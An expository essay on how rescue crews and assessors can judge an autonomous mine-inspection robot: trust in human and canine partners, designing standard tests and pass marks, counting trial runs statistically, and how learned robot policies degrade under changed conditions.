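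Airline accidents involve the right sort of danger but are a weaker comparison. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined flight crews, their errors and the conditions they flew in to learn more about those errors. Its *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990. People usually quote its findings that, among the accidents with available information, 73 percent happened on the first day the captain and first officer flew together, and 44 percent on their first flight together.

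These figures sound alarming, but what they mean depends on how often new pairs fly. Suppose that first-day pairs make 30 percent of all flights. Their accident rate, compared with that of other pairs, is then

(0.73 / 0.30) ÷ (0.27 / 0.70) ≈ 6.3,

so a flight with a new pair is about six times as likely to end in one of these accidents. If first-day pairs make 73 percent of all flights, the ratio is 1 and being new to each other makes no difference. New pairs may also differ in other ways, for instance by including more pilots who are new to the aircraft. With so few accidents, it would be hard to separate these causes.

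The experiment isolates the effect of training together, using a harmless task. The accident figures are weaker evidence that something similar happens where lives are at stake. It seems reasonable to expect a crew's first shifts with the scout to be the riskiest, even if the scout never changes.

### Strangers who work together at once

Many emergency teams have no time to get acquainted. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996) used the term "swift trust" for the trust that forms in temporary groups, such as film crews and cockpit crews, whose members start depending on one another straight away. When a paramedic from another town arrives at a mine, the crew doesn't know her, but it does know what paramedics do. It trusts her as it would any paramedic, because she has been trained, tested and certified. The crew then watches what she does and can withdraw that trust quickly.

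Researchers have developed the idea of swift trust further than they have tested it. *Trust Development in Swift Starting Action Teams*, by Wildman, Shuffler and colleagues, offers a theoretical framework because existing work gave no clear picture of how people come to trust a team of this kind. *Taking a leap of faith* (Nichele, Weerawardhana and Lu, 2025) reviews field studies, including one in which McLaren and Loosemore followed a multinational project team formed after a cyclone. Reputation, role and the members' need for one another all helped to build swift trust in that team. A robot may similarly gain trust from the reputation of the person responsible for it, since people in one experiment complied more readily when they heard about that reputation.

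Swift trust depends on certificates being reliable evidence of competence. Wilderness search teams in Colorado set their own requirements for dogs and handlers, and no universal standard exists. One handler there complained that a sheriff's deputy who has been out with a poorly qualified team will think worse of other teams.

A crew can also assume that a paramedic has many abilities that no examiner checked, because nearly every adult has them. The crew could rely on a certificate for the scout only for abilities that somebody had tested.

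| What the crew can take for granted in a certified rescuer | What somebody has to establish for the scout |
|---|---|
| She presses herself against the wall when a stretcher comes through | Whether it detects a stretcher team, and how much room it leaves in the narrowest passage |
| She notices when there is no longer anyone behind her | Whether it registers a missing person at all |
| She says so when dust stops her from seeing the roof | Whether it reports a blocked camera, or simply reports no loose slabs |
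| She knows on Friday what she knew on Monday | Whether its software or its estimates of slippery floors have changed since the last shift |

A person's certificate is also usually based on somebody having watched them work. Similarly, hospitals let trainee doctors do more on their own once senior staff have seen them cope.

### Search dogs

A search dog can do something its handler can't, but it can't explain itself, which puts it somewhere between a colleague and the scout. For *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, Mott and Williams interviewed three volunteer handlers for the Colorado School of Mines, using the pseudonyms Paul, David and William. The handlers had decades of combined experience, but three people are a very small sample.

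All three said new handlers tend to trust their dogs too little. On David's first mission, two hikers had climbed the wrong mountain. His dog tried to take him up a neighbouring peak, where the men were, but the people running the search told the team to stay in its assigned area. David didn't argue, although he knew that conditions favoured the dog. The hikers got home safely by themselves.

The handlers build trust in their dogs through what William called double-blind problems, in which somebody hides and neither the handler nor the tester knows where. A handler who knew could steer the dog without meaning to, and a tester who knew might give the place away by looking at it. When the dog finds the person, the handler has good evidence that it did so without help.

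Handlers also learn which conditions make a dog do badly. Dogs struggle to follow scent on a hot, dry day, when it rises, and find it easier in cool night air, when it flows downhill. Paul could explain how bacteria on shed skin cells give off the gas that he believes dogs follow. David's dog sat down whenever it lost the scent and waited for the wind to change back. David had trouble learning to recognize this and sometimes missed it.

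Knowing when a partner fails can matter more than how often it fails. Suppose one scout misses 5 percent of loose slabs, with no known pattern, and another misses 10 percent, but only where the air is dusty. With the second scout, the crew can sound the roof by hand in those places. If sounding finds nine out of ten of the slabs the scout missed, only 1 percent of loose slabs go undetected. With the first scout, the crew would have to sound nearly the whole roof to do as well, so the scout would save them little work.

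The handler and the dog also take turns leading. The dog leads while it follows a scent, because it has the better sense of smell. The handler takes over when they encounter something the dog doesn't understand, such as lightning, a helicopter or another team's search area. William warned against giving a dog constant directions. A crew could divide its work with the scout in much the same way, if the crew knew what the scout doesn't understand.

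The handler then has to convince people who have never met the dog. Around two one morning, Paul radioed that he was 98 percent sure his dog was trailing a missing woman up toward the continental divide, in the opposite direction from the one witnesses had given. The search commanders didn't believe him and, citing safety, ordered him back. The woman had gone the way the dog was heading, and she died before anyone found her.

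Stories like this may make too strong a case for trusting the dog, because handlers remember the searches in which the dog was right and command was wrong. Paul reckoned that when his team failed to find someone, nine times out of ten it was because the handler hadn't trusted the dog. Mott and Williams give no count of searches in which an equally confident handler followed a dog the wrong way, so nobody can check his estimate against their interviews. Command may also have had good reasons to call a volunteer off a mountain at night, even if the dog had picked up a scent.

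Paul expected robots to have the opposite problem at first, with command accepting their reports without question. But he had also seen drones do very well in demonstrations and then disappoint on real searches. After about the fifth time, people swore never to use one again. A handler has years with one dog to get past both reactions, and the dog's sense of smell won't change overnight, as a robot's abilities can with a software update.

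### What a crew cannot assume about a machine

People who can do a hard task can usually do easier tasks of the same kind. A rescuer who can find a hairline crack by lamplight, for example, can almost certainly see a boulder in the path. An examiner can therefore give rescuers a few hard tests and assume that those who pass can manage the easier tasks.

For a learned policy, somebody has to measure that probability. The scout may find hairline cracks because its practice runs included thousands of them, yet walk into a hanging plastic sheet because those runs included none. Driverless cars that can handle freeway traffic have driven between cones closing off a lane, though a learner driver would recognise the closure. Success at a hard task is still some evidence that a machine can do an easier one. A scout that can find cracks has a working camera, which the easier task may also need. But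 without trials, the assessor doesn't know how strong that evidence is.

A human colleague can also get hurt, and this makes her actions informative. Suppose she will walk under a slab only if the benefit of getting across outweighs the harm of being hit multiplied by the chance that the slab falls on her. If being hit is 1,000 times as bad for her as getting across is good, the others can infer from her crossing that she puts that chance below 1 in 1,000. If the scout's training score penalized damage to its body only five times as much as it rewarded a crossing, the scout would walk under any slab that it estimated had less than a 1 in 5 chance of falling on it. A developer can raise that penalty and include harm to the people who will follow, but the crew can't tell which number the developer chose by watching the scout cross.

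Greenberg and Marble (2023) write in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* that people follow many rules at work because breaking them could injure someone, and that a machine that is harder to injure may not need those rules. They suggest that designers ask whether the machine should follow them anyway, so that the people around it can tell what it will do. A scout that avoided bad roof, as a rescuer would, might take longer to cross a gallery, but the crew could learn something from its route.

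Fear doesn't always keep people safe either. The firefighters whom Pratt and colleagues interviewed worried about the "spark", a colleague so keen on fires that he turns up off duty and goes in. Fear can also make a person run. The scout won't panic, which is an advantage, but unfamiliar smoke may change its behaviour as much as panic changes a person's.

### Whether a machine can be a colleague

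Greenberg and Marble want people to build machine teammates, but they deny that people can trust a machine as they would a colleague. They argue that an autonomous system has nothing to lose, so it cannot feel vulnerable and people have no reason to expect it to understand their vulnerability. In their view, it can have benevolence and integrity only to the extent that its designers do. Of the qualities in the 1995 model, that leaves only ability, which in a machine means only reliability. They would therefore calibrate people's estimates of reliability without using the concept of trust.

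The best argument that people can rely on a partner without knowing whether it cares about them comes from the theory of joint activity. Two people carrying a stretcher through a door each have to predict and direct what the other does, but they don't have to know each other's motives. Handlers follow search dogs up mountains at night even though dogs can't make promises. Greenberg and Marble themselves cite a guide in which McDermott and colleagues say that an operator must be able to redirect an automated partner when the situation changes, override it, and stay in command. Engineers can meet all of these requirements with a machine that doesn't care about anyone.

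They answer this too by arguing that trust means accepting vulnerability and control removes it, so a person who can override a machine at any moment has no need to trust it. They point to an experiment in which people reported more trust in a robot that they controlled, and question what it measured. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it applies less well to the mine. The crew leader still depends on the scout even though she controls it, because if it misses a crack, she has no reason to press the stop button until the roof is coming down.

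Teammates have to be able to direct each other, and people may not do their part when the teammate is a machine. In an experiment by Walliser and colleagues, described by Greenberg and Marble, people worked with either a human or an autonomous agent. They sent about as many messages about the task to each, but sent acknowledgements only to the human. If the scout warns of gas and nobody acknowledges the warning, it has no way to confirm that the crew heard. A crew may need to learn to answer a machine, even if doing so feels silly.

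Predictability and mutual direction are therefore probably enough for work that the crew has planned and practised. Firefighters' reliance on integrity doesn't clearly contradict this. If they value integrity because it helps them predict what a partner will do when things go wrong, watching the scout in those situations could serve the same purpose. But they may value it because they want a partner who feels bound to them, and in that case nothing about the scout can replace it. The published findings don't show which explanation is right.

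The difference would show when something unplanned happens. One firefighter said of his partner, "if I get stuck he's not leaving". A colleague who finds a rescuer pinned under a beam will try to help her even if no one trained him for it, but the scout will do whatever its policy produces, which may be to walk round her and carry on checking the roof. A mine operator that sends five people in with the scout should therefore count only those five when it works out who could carry an injured rescuer out.

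## Testing the machine: choosing tasks, setting the pass mark and counting trials

A crew can take many of a certified rescuer's abilities for granted, but an assessor has to measure the scout's. This means choosing tasks, deciding how often the scout must succeed at them, and running enough trials to find out whether it does. Mistakes at any of these stages may go unnoticed. A scout that has passed a bad test can be more dangerous than an untested one, because the crew will rely on the result.

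### Tasks that anyone can repeat

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has spent years designing tests for bomb disposal and rescue robots. With the standards body ASTM International, it has developed more than 50 test methods for robots on land, in the air and in water. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* describes the parts of each test. The apparatus is a cheap, reproducible stand-in for a real task, such as a hurdle or a bed of gravel. The procedure is a script for the operator. The metric is a number, such as how many repetitions the robot completes, which testers can divide by the time taken to get a rate. Testers also record every fault, which is any failure that stops the robot from completing the repetitions, including a crash of the operator's software.

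In one speed test, the robot drives along a 24-metre line and around an obstacle at each end. On the score sheet in NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021), the tester circles the number of each successful lap and crosses out the number of each failed one.

NIST's *Ground Tests* (2022) lists 39 tests for ground robots, 20 of which were already standards. The lanes come in several widths, with clearances from 30 centimetres to 2.4 metres, so a robot for collapsed buildings is tested on a tighter course than one for open ground. Testers can make a task harder by raising the hurdle or replacing gravel with wooden blocks of different heights, while keeping the procedure and metric the same. They add darkness or water separately so they can see what caused a drop in the score. Two fire services on different continents can use the tests to compare their robots without bringing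 them together.

Most of these tests would need changes before an assessor could use them on the scout. NIST defines a response robot as remotely operated, so a score usually measures a robot and its driver together. A few of the newer ones test autonomy, by requiring the robot to avoid holes by itself, for example, or to get through doorways only 20 percent wider than its body.

For roof inspection, the assessor would have to build a new test setup, perhaps a mock tunnel with ceiling panels that a technician can loosen or bolt tight between runs. Some panels must be sound, because a scout that reported every panel as loose would find all the loose ones and still be useless. The assessor therefore needs to measure both the share of loose panels that the scout reports and the share of sound panels that it wrongly reports as loose.

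### A trial in an empty shop

A standard test isolates one ability under tidy conditions, which are rare in rescue work. Stormont and Allan (2009), in *Managing Risk in Disaster Scenarios with Autonomous Robots*, describe how a team took two remotely operated rescue robots to a mudslide in La Conchita, California, in 2005. The first lost a track on a lump of clay while its operator could still see it. The team ran the second only to show rescuers what it could do, in a house that had already been searched, and its tracks got tangled in a shag carpet. The team had to retrieve both robots by hand. A tester who builds courses out of timber and gravel may well overlook household hazards such as carpet.

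Realistic trials can reveal problems like these before a disaster does. Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, ran a trial in an empty shop unit with poor light, obstacles and hard-to-reach surfaces. Robots had to find their way through the building, detect and sample contamination, and clean it up. They included a drone that takes swabs and sprays decontaminant, a robot dog, four-wheeled vehicles, and a ground vehicle with an arm that would work alongside a tethered drone. Dstl also noted that drones can struggle with indoor air currents and with walls that are the same colour as the structures around them, which would be easy to leave off a list of hazards.

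Dstl's announcement gives no success rates or numbers of runs. The trial may have been useful for deciding what to test next, but a mine operator could not use the published account to estimate how often any of these machines would succeed. Some of the vehicles can switch from autonomous to remote control, so any success rate would also have to be reported with whether the machine or a remote operator was driving.

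The assessor can get some of the benefits of both approaches by putting scored tasks inside a realistic exercise, as NIST's *Measuring and Comparing Response Robot Capabilities and Remote Operator Proficiency* (2020) suggests. For the scout, the mock ceiling panels could go into a training gallery full of smoke, hoses and people. Each run would take much longer to prepare, so it makes sense to test the scout in the plain tunnel first and use the gallery only if it does well there. Gallery runs still test the scout only in staged conditions, and predicting its performance beyond them takes other methods.

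### The pass mark

The assessor should set the pass mark before the first run, when nobody yet has a score to defend. A simple rule comes from comparing gains and losses. Suppose that relying on the scout gains the crew *B* when it succeeds and costs them *C* when it fails, compared with doing the job without it. If it succeeds with probability *p*, relying on it gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, which is positive when

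*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the pass mark is 90 percent. If a failure only wastes about as much time as a success saves, any success rate above 50 percent is enough.

The rule isn't enough where failure can kill. To use it, somebody has to express a death in the same units as minutes saved, and the answer depends almost entirely on that choice. With *C* at 999 times *B* the mark is 99.9 percent, and at 9,999 times *B* it is 99.99 percent. The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, so the mark is the same even if a mine's owners enjoy most of *B* while five rescuers bear all of *C*.

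Repeated use makes a failure more likely. A scout that succeeds 90 percent of the time has only a 12 percent chance of completing 20 jobs without a failure (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). That may be acceptable if a failure means a late report, but not if it means a slab falls on a rescuer. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

The assessor therefore needs a separate limit for failures that can kill, and can use the formula for other failures. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) report in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that the US military already does something similar with systems containing explosives. It typically fields them only after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. It relies on analysis because no feasible number of trials could demonstrate odds that low.

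NIST's usual target is much lower, at 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence, though the test's sponsor can change it. One failure in five may be acceptable for a robot that inspects a suspicious parcel while everyone stands well back, but it would be a poor standard for a roof that people are about to walk under.

### How many runs

Suppose the scout succeeds with probability *R* on every run and the runs don't affect one another. It then completes *n* runs without a failure with probability *R*ⁿ. A scout that is 90 percent reliable will complete 22 clean runs about one time in ten, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, and a worse scout will do so less often. An assessor who sees 22 clean runs can therefore claim at least 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. In general, *n* clean runs show a reliability of at least *R* with confidence 1 − *R*ⁿ.

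Here, 90 percent confidence means that a scout at or below the mark would pass the test at most one time in ten, not that this particular scout has a 90 percent chance of being good enough.

| Reliability to show, at 90 percent confidence | Runs if none fails | Runs if one fails | Runs if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 11 | 18 | 25 |
| 90 percent | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 95 percent | 45 | 77 | 105 |
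| 99 percent | 230 | 388 | 531 |

Requiring a test with no failures takes fewer runs but rejects many good machines. A scout that is 95 percent reliable exceeds a 90 percent pass mark, yet it completes 22 runs without a failure only about a third of the time. If the assessor plans 38 runs and allows one failure, the scout's chance of passing rises to 43 percent, so the developer of a good scout should want the longer test.

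The assessor has to choose a row and column in advance. If one of 22 runs fails, extending the test to 38 runs and allowing one failure gives a weak scout a second chance to pass. A scout that is exactly 90 percent reliable passes this combined test 14 percent of the time, so the assessor can no longer claim 90 percent confidence.

NIST's score sheet allows for testers who extend a trial after a fault, though this may not be deliberate. To show 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence, it requires 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one, or 30 with three. Each requirement is stricter than a single fixed-length test would need; for example, eight repetitions without a fault would be enough. But a tester may start with 10 repetitions and extend to 20 and then 30 if the robot falls short. Under that procedure, a robot that is exactly 80 percent reliable has a 19.5 percent chance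 of passing at one of the three stages, just under the 20 percent that 80 percent confidence allows.

Comparing two machines takes far more runs than checking one against a generous pass mark. To tell a scout that succeeds 90 percent of the time from one that succeeds 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one, the assessor needs about 200 runs of each. Robotics researchers often use only 20. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a difference between 60 and 70 percent over 20 trials may be noise. Even 20 successes in 20 trials give a 95 percent confidence interval with a lower bound of only 83.2 percent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten points takes about 100 real runs.

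These numbers hold only if each run brings new information. Suppose the assessor sends the scout past each of ten ceiling panels five times. If the 50 runs were independent and all succeeded, they would show 90 percent reliability with over 99 percent confidence. But a scout that recognises a crack once will probably recognise it again. If the outcome depends entirely on the panel, the assessor has only ten observations, and the confidence is 65 percent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same rule to objects a robot hasn't met before, so testers should count objects rather than runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, has a related problem because each job begins with the mess left by earlier jobs. Testers therefore have to count whole runs or correct for the dependence between jobs.

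Machines that share a policy aren't independent either. Sparrow and colleagues warn that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way. If they do, a second scout sent to check the first will miss nearly all the loose slabs that the first one missed. A crew whose scouts each miss 10 percent of loose slabs therefore can't assume that both will miss only 1 percent.

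### Stopping early

A tester who planned 200 runs may want to stop after 20 if the answer already seems obvious. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every run, and stopping as soon as it comes out positive, makes a false positive more likely because each repeat is another chance to get one by luck. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated this with a widely used test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* and found that its error rate rose above the 5 percent limit.

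Their alternative, STEP, is a sequential test, which lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester first sets a maximum number of trials and a total risk of declaring a false winner, such as 5 percent. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the trials. Before testing begins, a computer works out which combinations of successes justify stopping after each trial while keeping the total risk within the limit. If the evidence is still weak when the trials run out, the tester declares no winner.

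Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with earlier sequential tests on robots that had learned from human demonstrations. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56 and 92 percent of 50 runs each, and the tests would have told them apart after 17 to 23 runs each. In another task, a robot put a carrot on a plate with two different amounts of clutter around it. It succeeded 59 and 68 percent of the time, and 100 runs in each condition were not enough to establish a difference. STEP needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than the earlier tests. Its advantage was largest in close comparisons, which need the most trials. When one policy was far better than the other, all the tests stopped after a similar number of trials.

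An assessor with one scout and a fixed pass mark of 90 percent can use a simpler method, a running score that starts at 1. The assessor multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90 (about 1.09) after each success and by 0.02/0.10 (0.2) after each failure, and passes the scout if the score reaches 10. For a scout that is exactly 90 percent reliable, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, and for a worse scout it is below 1. So the score of a scout no better than 90 percent reliable does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. This limit holds even if the assessor checks the score after every run and stops at any time.

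This scheme needs 28 runs without a failure, six more than the fixed test, and each failure adds about 19 more runs. In exchange, a scout that fails once can still pass. A scout that is 99 percent reliable will finish in 28 runs about three times out of four, while the fixed plan that allows two failures takes 52. The 0.98 is the assessor's guess at the scout's reliability. A bad guess makes the test longer, but the error limit still holds.

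*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses a running score of this kind to compare two policies, and it gives partial credit. Under pass/fail scoring, a robot that completes 90 percent of a task and one that never moves would both score zero. On data from real and simulated robots, the method needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than tests of a fixed size. Partial credit makes sense for a developer choosing between two designs, but it can mislead in roof inspection. A scout that examines 90 percent of a gallery correctly and then misses the loose slab would score high, and the crew would still walk under the slab.

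An assessor comparing five candidate scouts has ten pairs to test, and if the permitted risk of error is split among all ten, each comparison needs stronger evidence. Once the test has decided a pair, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) passes that pair's share of the risk to the remaining pairs. It also uses simulations to help choose which robots to run next. If the simulations are wrong, the ranking takes longer, but the limit on errors doesn't change. *AnyRank* needed up to half as many hardware trials as earlier rigorous methods. The top-ranked machine may still fall short of the pass mark, so the assessor has to check that separately.

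Simulated runs can replace some of the real ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes work in which simulation saved up to a quarter of the hardware trials when simulated and real results were closely correlated, and none when they weren't.

### Deaths are too rare to test for

Better statistics can't make it practical to test for something that almost never happens. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers, who were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Using the formula for clean runs, with each mile as a run, they found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death for 95 percent confidence. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

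That is the easy case because it assumes no deaths. If the cars killed 20 percent fewer people than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles, which would take 225 years, to have even a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference. Safer cars are harder to assess because they produce fewer failures to count.

A mine needs fewer trials, but it also has fewer machines to run them. Suppose the assessor will tolerate at most one lethal error in 10,000 entries. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes almost 30,000 entries without a lethal error. At ten entries a day, that would take more than eight years, and the developer would replace the software many times before the trial ended. The trial would also expose people to the scout's mistakes before anyone knew whether those mistakes were lethal.

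Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods. But they found that a few million miles could be enough to assess injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. An assessor can similarly count the ordinary errors that must happen before a death. Suppose the scout misses one loose slab in 100 on the mock ceiling, a rescuer sounding the roof by hand overlooks one in ten, and a slab that both miss falls on somebody one time in 50. Multiplying these rates gives one death for every 50,000 loose slabs, and ordinary trials can measure at least the first two.

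The multiplication is the weak point because it assumes that the errors are unrelated. Falling rock might drown out the rescuer's tapping in the same places where dust blocks the scout's camera. If the rescuer overlooked every slab that the scout missed, the figure would be one in 5,000. This kind of argument can support a claim that no trial could establish, but the assessor has to test the links together, in the conditions most likely to make several fail at once.

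Sparrow and colleagues raise a more general objection to trial counts. An autonomous system can meet so many combinations of inputs, memory contents and missions that testers can't try even a representative sample, and usually nobody knows how often each combination will occur. A count of clean runs is therefore informative only about conditions like those tested. They recommend recording what the machine perceived and how it chose its action, so that after a failure engineers can tell whether it failed to detect the slab or detected it and ranked something else higher.

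### How a test can mislead

Even with enough runs, a test can give the wrong answer if the developer knows the course too well. NIST doesn't intend its tests to be a surprise, and it encourages developers to practise. The developer also supplies the expert operators, so the score shows the best the robot can do. That's reasonable for a remotely operated robot, but for a machine with a learned policy, practice on the course can become training data. The scout may then learn to recognise the loose panels by their bolts. The assessor can publish the format of the test but draw the arrangement of panels by lot on the day, after the developer has handed over the software.

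Choosing which results to show has a similar effect. Suppose a scout succeeds in 80 percent of runs at every task and takes 20 different tests of ten runs each. It has about a 90 percent chance of a perfect score on at least one test, and the developer could publish only that result. The rules in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* guard against this by requiring every applicable test, usually more than 20.

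People also help robots without meaning to cheat. An operator nudges the scout away from a wall, or a technician lifts its foot off a cable, and everyone remembers the run as a success. If 36 of 40 runs appear to succeed but six of those needed small rescues, the success rate without help is 75 percent, not 90. NIST makes operators work out of sight and sound of the robot, which prevents much of this. The autonomous cars that Kalra and Paddock wrote about nearly always had a trained person at the wheel ready to take over, and developers had to work out afterwards what each car would have done alone. If someone will be free to help the scout in the real mine, its success rate with help is worth knowing too, but the assessor should report the two rates separately and log every intervention.

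Teams are more likely to discard failed runs than successful ones, because they look for problems with the test only after a failure. They notice that the battery was low or the floor was wetter than planned, and agree that the run shouldn't count. If a scout fails five runs out of 30 and the team discards three of the failures, its success rate rises from 83 to 93 percent. The assessor should write down the grounds for discarding a run beforehand and leave the decision to someone who doesn't know how the run ended. Dog handlers take the same precaution when they hide somebody without telling the tester where. Publishing the number of trials also helps. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena, a large comparison of robot policies across seven institutions, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy.

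The developer might also fix a fault halfway through testing. If the scout completes 11 clean runs, receives a software update and completes 11 more, the assessor has tested two machines. Each has shown 90 percent reliability with only 69 percent confidence. The update may well have improved the scout, but as the school bus fault in Waymo's cars showed, a sensible change can disrupt a feature that nobody touched. NIST requires developers to keep the robot's configuration unchanged for the whole suite of tests, so they can't fit a light arm for the speed test and a strong one for lifting.

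A scout that adjusts itself is harder to keep unchanged between runs. Its estimates of slippery floors change with every crossing, so by the last run it may take routes it would have avoided in the first. The assessor can restore the same saved estimates before each run, which keeps the runs comparable but tests a scout that doesn't learn from one run to the next. Letting the estimates build up over a simulated week of work is closer to what the crew will encounter, but then each week counts as one run, and 22 clean runs would take 22 simulated weeks.

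## Judging behaviour in conditions that were not tested

Sooner or later, the scout will face conditions in a mine fire that nobody has tested it in. The assessor then has to decide how far its pass rate from other conditions still applies.

Suppose the scout inspects a stretch of roof correctly 95 percent of the time in clear air and 60 percent of the time in smoke. If 70 percent of the stretches on a mission are clear and 30 percent are smoky, its overall success rate is

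0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 percent.

If the fire spreads and only 20 percent of the stretches stay clear, the rate falls to

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 percent,

though nothing about the scout has changed. The 84.5 percent depended on how often the scout met smoke as well as on how well it worked there. The assessor should therefore keep a separate rate for each condition, so that a crew leader can combine them in the proportions she expects. She will have no rate for steam from a burst pipe, though, unless somebody tests the scout in steam or finds a way to predict the result.

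### How far learned policies fall

Researchers have measured such drops in performance mostly with simulated robot arms. In LIBERO, a popular set of tabletop tasks, a learned policy receives camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a tin of soup in a basket, and moves the arm. Many policies succeed more than 90 percent of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training tasks, with only slight differences in the objects' starting positions.

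Researchers ran three robot control policies 50 times on each task in a simulator. They moved the objects further from their usual places, changed the objects' appearance, reworded the instruction, set a different task or altered the background. For two of the policies, OpenVLA and π0, success dropped sharply to zero once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with rearranged objects, π0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time and the other two never did.

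The arm also reached for a bottle that the researchers had removed, and it made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised their movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger successor, reports similar behaviour but does not treat it as proof of memorisation, which seems more careful. The success rates on ordinary tasks did not reveal this behaviour.

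In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies, changing seven factors one at a time. The table gives success rates, in percent, for three of the policies.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
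| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Noise in the images | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The three policies' success rates are within three percentage points of one another in unchanged conditions. When the camera viewpoint changes, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds more than half the time, while UniVLA almost never does.

Rewording the instructions did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that controls a robot arm, because it made little use of the words. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, the success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they named a different object to pick up, success fell almost to zero, because the arm tended to go on fetching the original one. An assessor can run a similar check on the scout by covering its camera. If it still reports sound roof as often as before, its good results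 in smoke are not evidence that it can judge a roof there.

Newer policies do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent success across the LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with 98.2 percent without them. Its policy succeeded 96.2 percent of the time from unfamiliar starting poses, while none of the ten earlier policies did much better than 50 percent. New camera viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain unsolved.

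Varied training also helps, but more with some changes than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with new starting poses. After this training, new viewpoints are no longer unfamiliar, so the higher score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a kind of change that its training did not include.

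Conditions can also change during a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies with 22 changes made before the start and 20 made while the arm was working. Success rates ranged from 63.8 to 98.5 percent with no change, from 33.9 to 71.2 percent with changes before the start, and from 35.3 to 81.8 percent with changes midway. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded 56.7 percent of the time when the place to put the object had moved before the start, and 29.2 percent when it moved midway. With camera changes, the same policy succeeded 6.3 percent of the time when they were made before the start and 60.8 percent when they were made midway. So a scout that works well in a gallery already full of smoke may do badly when smoke arrives halfway along, or the other way round.

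How well a machine performs under mild changes in conditions is a poor guide to how it will perform under strong ones. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven robot control policies under 22 changes, each at three strengths, and success rates fell from 79–97 percent to 40–63 percent. Under motion blur, the policy OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 percent of its ordinary success rate at the mildest strength, 28.6 percent at the middle one and 2.2 percent at the strongest. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 percent at all three.

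These overall figures are again averages over a mix, this time of 22 changes. Ten affect vision and two affect the physical surroundings, so vision counts five times as much as the surroundings. Chen and colleagues point out that a robot with frequent communication delays needs a different mix from one that works in poor light.

All of these benchmarks build on LIBERO and may share its faults. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checked whether scores on five benchmarks are good evidence of general ability, for instance whether a policy can succeed by a shortcut. LIBERO failed several of these checks. The exact percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to how a walking robot would perform in a mine, but the results still show that policies with nearly equal ordinary scores can fail under quite different changes.

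### From a simulated robot to a physical one

Simulators can often rank policies correctly. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), success at picking up objects in simulation correlated at 0.96 with results from 752 physical picking tasks, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The evidence for opening and closing things was weaker, with fewer physical trials. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that its simulator ranked four policies exactly as a physical benchmark did, though a random ordering of four would match one time in 24.

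Simulated success rates can correlate highly with physical ones and still be wrong. If three policies succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time in simulation and 60, 50 and 40 percent of the time on a physical robot, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated rate is 30 points too high. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in matched simulated and physical scenes, with 30 runs of each combination, and found a correlation of 0.91 for task success. It concluded that simulation predicts which policy is safer "but not how unsafe it is". One policy did show the same fault in both, knocking over the object in front of a drawer before opening it.

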